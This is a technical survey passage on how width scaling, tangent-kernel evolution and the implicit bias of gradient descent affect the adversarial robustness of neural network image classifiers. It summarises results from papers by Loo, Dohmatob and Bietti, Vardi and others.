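### How the scaling decides whether features change

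In the kernel regime, the output of a network with one hidden layer of m neurons is a sum over neurons multiplied by a factor of order 1/√m, and a single training step changes each neuron's value by only about 1/√m.

Replacing the factor 1/√m with 1/m and making the learning rate m times larger makes the features change as well as the output. The derivative of the output with respect to one neuron's weights is then of order 1/m, but the larger step changes each neuron's value by order 1. The total change in the output is still of order 1.

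*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* extends this to deep fully connected networks. The table gives the scaling with width m, leaving out constants and the input dimension.

| Layer | Kernel regime: initial weight variance | Kernel regime: learning rate | Feature learning: initial weight variance | Feature learning: learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | m |
| Middle | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m | 1 |
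| Output | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m² | 1/m |

The paper calls the feature-learning version the maximal update parametrisation, because every layer changes as much as it can without the outputs blowing up.

Standard software initializes networks with the same variances as the kernel regime but uses one learning rate for all layers. The paper shows that this rate must shrink like 1/m to keep the outputs finite, and that the resulting limit is also a kernel regime. In its CIFAR-10 experiments with two hidden layers, the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/m.

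Practical networks learn features because their width is finite. At width m = 512, 1/√m is still about 0.04, and small changes to the features can build up over thousands of steps. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies to a fixed number of steps as the width grows.

### Robustness in the feature-learning limit

The paper proves that the output of the untrained network converges to zero in every stable scaling that learns features. In the example above, the initial output is a sum of m random terms divided by m, so its typical size is 1/√m. Shrinking the output doesn't change any labels, so the guarantee for untrained networks still holds at large finite width.

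The consequences are larger after training. A network in the kernel regime can keep some of the vulnerability of its random initial function, but in the feature-learning limit the initial function is zero. The trained function in this limit is also deterministic once we fix the data and the order of the examples, so it is not a Gaussian process over draws of the weights. De Palma and colleagues' proof relies on the output at x₀ being random, so it doesn't apply here.

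The limit can be computed exactly in some cases. The paper does this for word embeddings and for learning new characters from a few examples, and in both cases the limit outperformed the kernel limits and finite networks. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) treats infinite-width limits for any architecture and for adaptive optimisers. But computing the limit requires tracking the distribution of the neurons' values through every training step, and it doesn't produce a simple kernel from which to calculate a distance to the decision boundary.

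### The tangent kernel of a real network during training

At finite width, we can calculate the tangent kernel from the current weights and track how it changes during training. Loo, Hasani and colleagues did this for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022). They trained networks with or without adversarial training for up to 100 passes through the data, and calculated the kernel on 500 training images. The main experiments used perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of 4/255.

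With both kinds of training, the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 passes, but the final kernels differed. The adversarially trained kernel spread its weight over more directions and was less specialised to individual classes. When the researchers switched from ordinary to adversarial training after 50 passes, the kernel changed only a little compared with its rapid change at the start. The ordinary kernel therefore seems closer to the adversarial one than to the initial one.

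To test whether the kernel itself provides robustness, they then froze it and trained a new classifier on it for another 100 passes. This classifier is the network's linear approximation around its weights at the time of freezing, minus the network's output at those weights, so its output starts at zero and it keeps the network's features but not its predictions. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under a multi-step gradient attack, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

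| Frozen kernel | New classifier trained on clean images | New classifier trained adversarially |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0% (34.1%) | 6.3% (10.5%) |
| After ordinary training | 41.4% (85.1%) | 76.2% (84.9%) |
| After adversarial training | 55.5% (79.7%) | 57.5% (81.2%) |

Ordinary adversarial training, with no frozen kernel, reached 51.8% accuracy under attack and 81.6% on clean images. A classifier built on the adversarially trained kernel therefore kept all of that robustness, even though it was not itself trained on attacked images. With the kernel from the tenth pass, the figure was 62.1%. Freezing the kernel mattered, because when training started from the same point but let the kernel change, accuracy under attack fell to about 45%, although the kernel moved only slightly.

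The 41.4% is more surprising, because an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 has almost no accuracy under this attack. Loo and colleagues suggest that the network fits most of the data early, while its kernel is still fragile, and develops more robust features too late for them to affect its predictions much. The figure also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 10 points over three runs.

I would not read much into the 76.2%.

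The attack was designed for ordinary networks, and Loo and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it to be reliable against linearised ones. They have no clear explanation for the result. Claims that Bayesian networks are robust did not hold once Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks.

Adversarial examples computed from the initial tangent kernel didn't transfer at all to the trained networks. The initial kernel is evidently a poor predictor of adversarial examples for a practical residual network. Tsilivis and Kempe found that such examples did transfer to wide two-layer networks trained with small learning rates, which stay close to the kernel regime.

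### A later study with a longer training run

Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained the same architecture for 200 passes with perturbations of size 8/255. They cut the learning rate by a factor of 10 after 100 and 150 passes, a common schedule for adversarial training. The kernel changed quickly for about 10 passes, stayed almost still until pass 100, and changed sharply again after the first cut in the learning rate. A description with one learning stage followed by a fixed kernel therefore fits only the first 100 passes.

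During the first 100 passes of the longer run, the kernels of robust networks spread over more directions, as Loo and colleagues had found. But after the learning rate fell, this difference between ordinary training and the most common form of adversarial training disappeared, so a wider spread isn't a dependable sign of robustness.

The two studies disagree about the early kernels. Li, Li and colleagues conclude that all their training methods reach the same kernel and separate only after the cut, whereas Loo and colleagues found distinct kernels within 30 passes. The later study's practical test supports the view that the early difference doesn't matter. Training on only clean images for the first 100 passes and attacked images afterwards gave similar accuracy and robustness in 64% of the training time.

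### Accuracy and gradient size in different regimes

Experiments on real networks can't easily separate the effects of the data, the random start and the learned features. Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare the regimes in a model simple enough to solve. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, the training data are unlimited, and the network has to learn the quadratic function

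f*(x) = x·Bx − tr(B),

where B is a fixed symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. The width m and the input dimension n grow in proportion. The measure of vulnerability is the average squared length of the input gradient, divided by the same quantity for f*. The test error is scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

For quadratic activations and B proportional to the identity matrix, their formulas give the following values.

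| What training changes | Error, m = n/2 | Squared gradient, m = n/2 | Error, m = 2n | Squared gradient, m = 2n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only (random features) | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Hidden weights, linearised (tangent kernel) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden weights, fully trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

Random features are the most robust by this measure and the least accurate. In every case the error and the squared gradient add up to 1, which Dohmatob and Bietti describe as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

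With quadratic activations, the trade-off follows from a short calculation. A function x·Ax − tr(A), with A symmetric, has variance 2‖A‖² and average squared gradient 4‖A‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries, so the average squared gradient is always twice the variance. In a least-squares fit, the variance of the fitted function and the error add up to the variance of the target. The model's average squared gradient, as a fraction of the target's, and the error, as a fraction of the target's variance, therefore add up to 1. A model that captures a third of the target's variance has a third of its average squared gradient, and a model that always predicts zero counts as perfectly robust. The measure suits regression, but gradient length alone doesn't determine the distance to a decision boundary.

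Learning features can make a network more accurate. If the target depends on only one direction in the input, a fully trained network can learn it exactly. A model that uses random features drawn equally from all directions learns almost none of it when n is large, however many features it has per input dimension.

Dohmatob and Bietti also consider the "lazy" version of the tangent-kernel model, which keeps the network's initial function. They state that this function makes the trained network less robust without affecting its test error. That can't be right when m is at least n, because the error is then zero, so the trained function equals the target and has the same gradients. The linearised model can represent the initial function exactly, so complete training cancels it. In their own analysis of training only the output weights, the initial function likewise has no effect after complete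 training. With regularisation, which acts like early stopping, part of it remains and worsens both error and robustness.

### Gradient descent can choose a fragile network

Vulnerability can come from training as well as from the random start. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that training can produce a vulnerable network even when a robust one fits the same data.

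Their proof uses an earlier theorem about where training ends up. Suppose a ReLU network with one hidden layer trains with logistic loss and infinitely small steps, and at some point labels every example correctly with a small enough loss. From then on, its weights grow without bound, so it can't stay near its starting point. The direction of the weight vector θ converges to a stationary point of this problem:

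minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Small weights don't imply a distant boundary. Take n training inputs, each with a single nonzero entry √n in a different position, and give half of them the label 1 and half −1. Two networks with one neuron per example both output exactly the right label:

- The first network has the hidden weights 2xᵢ/n and biases of −1. Each neuron responds only near its own example, and an adversary has to move an input by at least √n/2 to bring the output to zero.
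- The second network has the hidden weights xᵢ/n and no biases. Its weights are smaller, but every neuron is on the verge of switching on at every other example. An adversary can raise all the neurons of the opposite class slightly at the same time, and a total distance of about 1.41 is enough.

For n = 3,072, these distances are 50% and 2.6% of the input's length. The second network is better by the criterion that training favours.

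The general theorem covers N nearly perpendicular training inputs of length √n, with a fixed share in each class. At every stationary point, adding or subtracting a single perturbation changes the network's labels for all the training inputs. This perturbation points along the sum of yᵢxᵢ and has length of order √(n/N). A robust network exists for the same data, and changing its labels requires perturbations of length of order √n. The result holds for any width and any starting weights.

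The theorem restricts N severely, allowing only about eight training examples for random inputs with n = 3,072. In the experiments, however, the same kind of perturbation worked for far larger datasets, with up to n^1.5 examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result from training inputs to new ones. The data form k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √n, and each cluster has one label. Gradient flow finds a network that classifies new inputs accurately, but a single perturbation of order √(n/k) changes its predictions on almost all of them. Fooling a network with one neuron per cluster would require perturbations longer than √n/8. When the clusters are tight, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is much more robust than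 the trained network.

This theorem is also about very high dimensions. At n = 3,072, its conditions allow at most nine clusters, even if the centres are exactly perpendicular and each input lies within about 1 of its centre.

These perturbations match the scale of those for random networks only when the number of perpendicular examples or clusters is close to n, and are longer otherwise. The gradients of two independent random fully connected networks at the same input have unrelated directions, so a short attack on one rarely works on the other. The perturbations in these theorems, by contrast, depend only on the data, so they work on every network that training might reach. Adversarial examples that transfer between separately trained networks are therefore easier to explain by training than by random weights.

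### Averaged features and finer labels

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) study gradient descent over a finite time, not only where it ends. They train the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network from small random weights, on clusters with exactly perpendicular centres. They fix the output weights at 1/m and −1/m, the same factor that produced feature learning in the opening example.

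Each hidden neuron provably learns a nearly equal average of cluster centres instead of specialising in one. This makes the network sensitive to all k centres, and perturbations of order √(n/k) can change its predictions. If the training labels identify the cluster instead of only the class, the network learns the centres separately. Merging its outputs into two classes gives a classifier with the best possible robustness, of order √n.

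In their experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, finer labels also improved robustness without adversarial training. De Palma and colleagues' binary tasks merged ten digits or ten kinds of object into two groups, so coarse labels may explain some of the vulnerability they measured after training. Training the same residual network on all ten labels and merging them afterwards would show how much. The theorem can't predict the answer, since it covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer and assumes perpendicular clusters, which photographs of different objects don't form.
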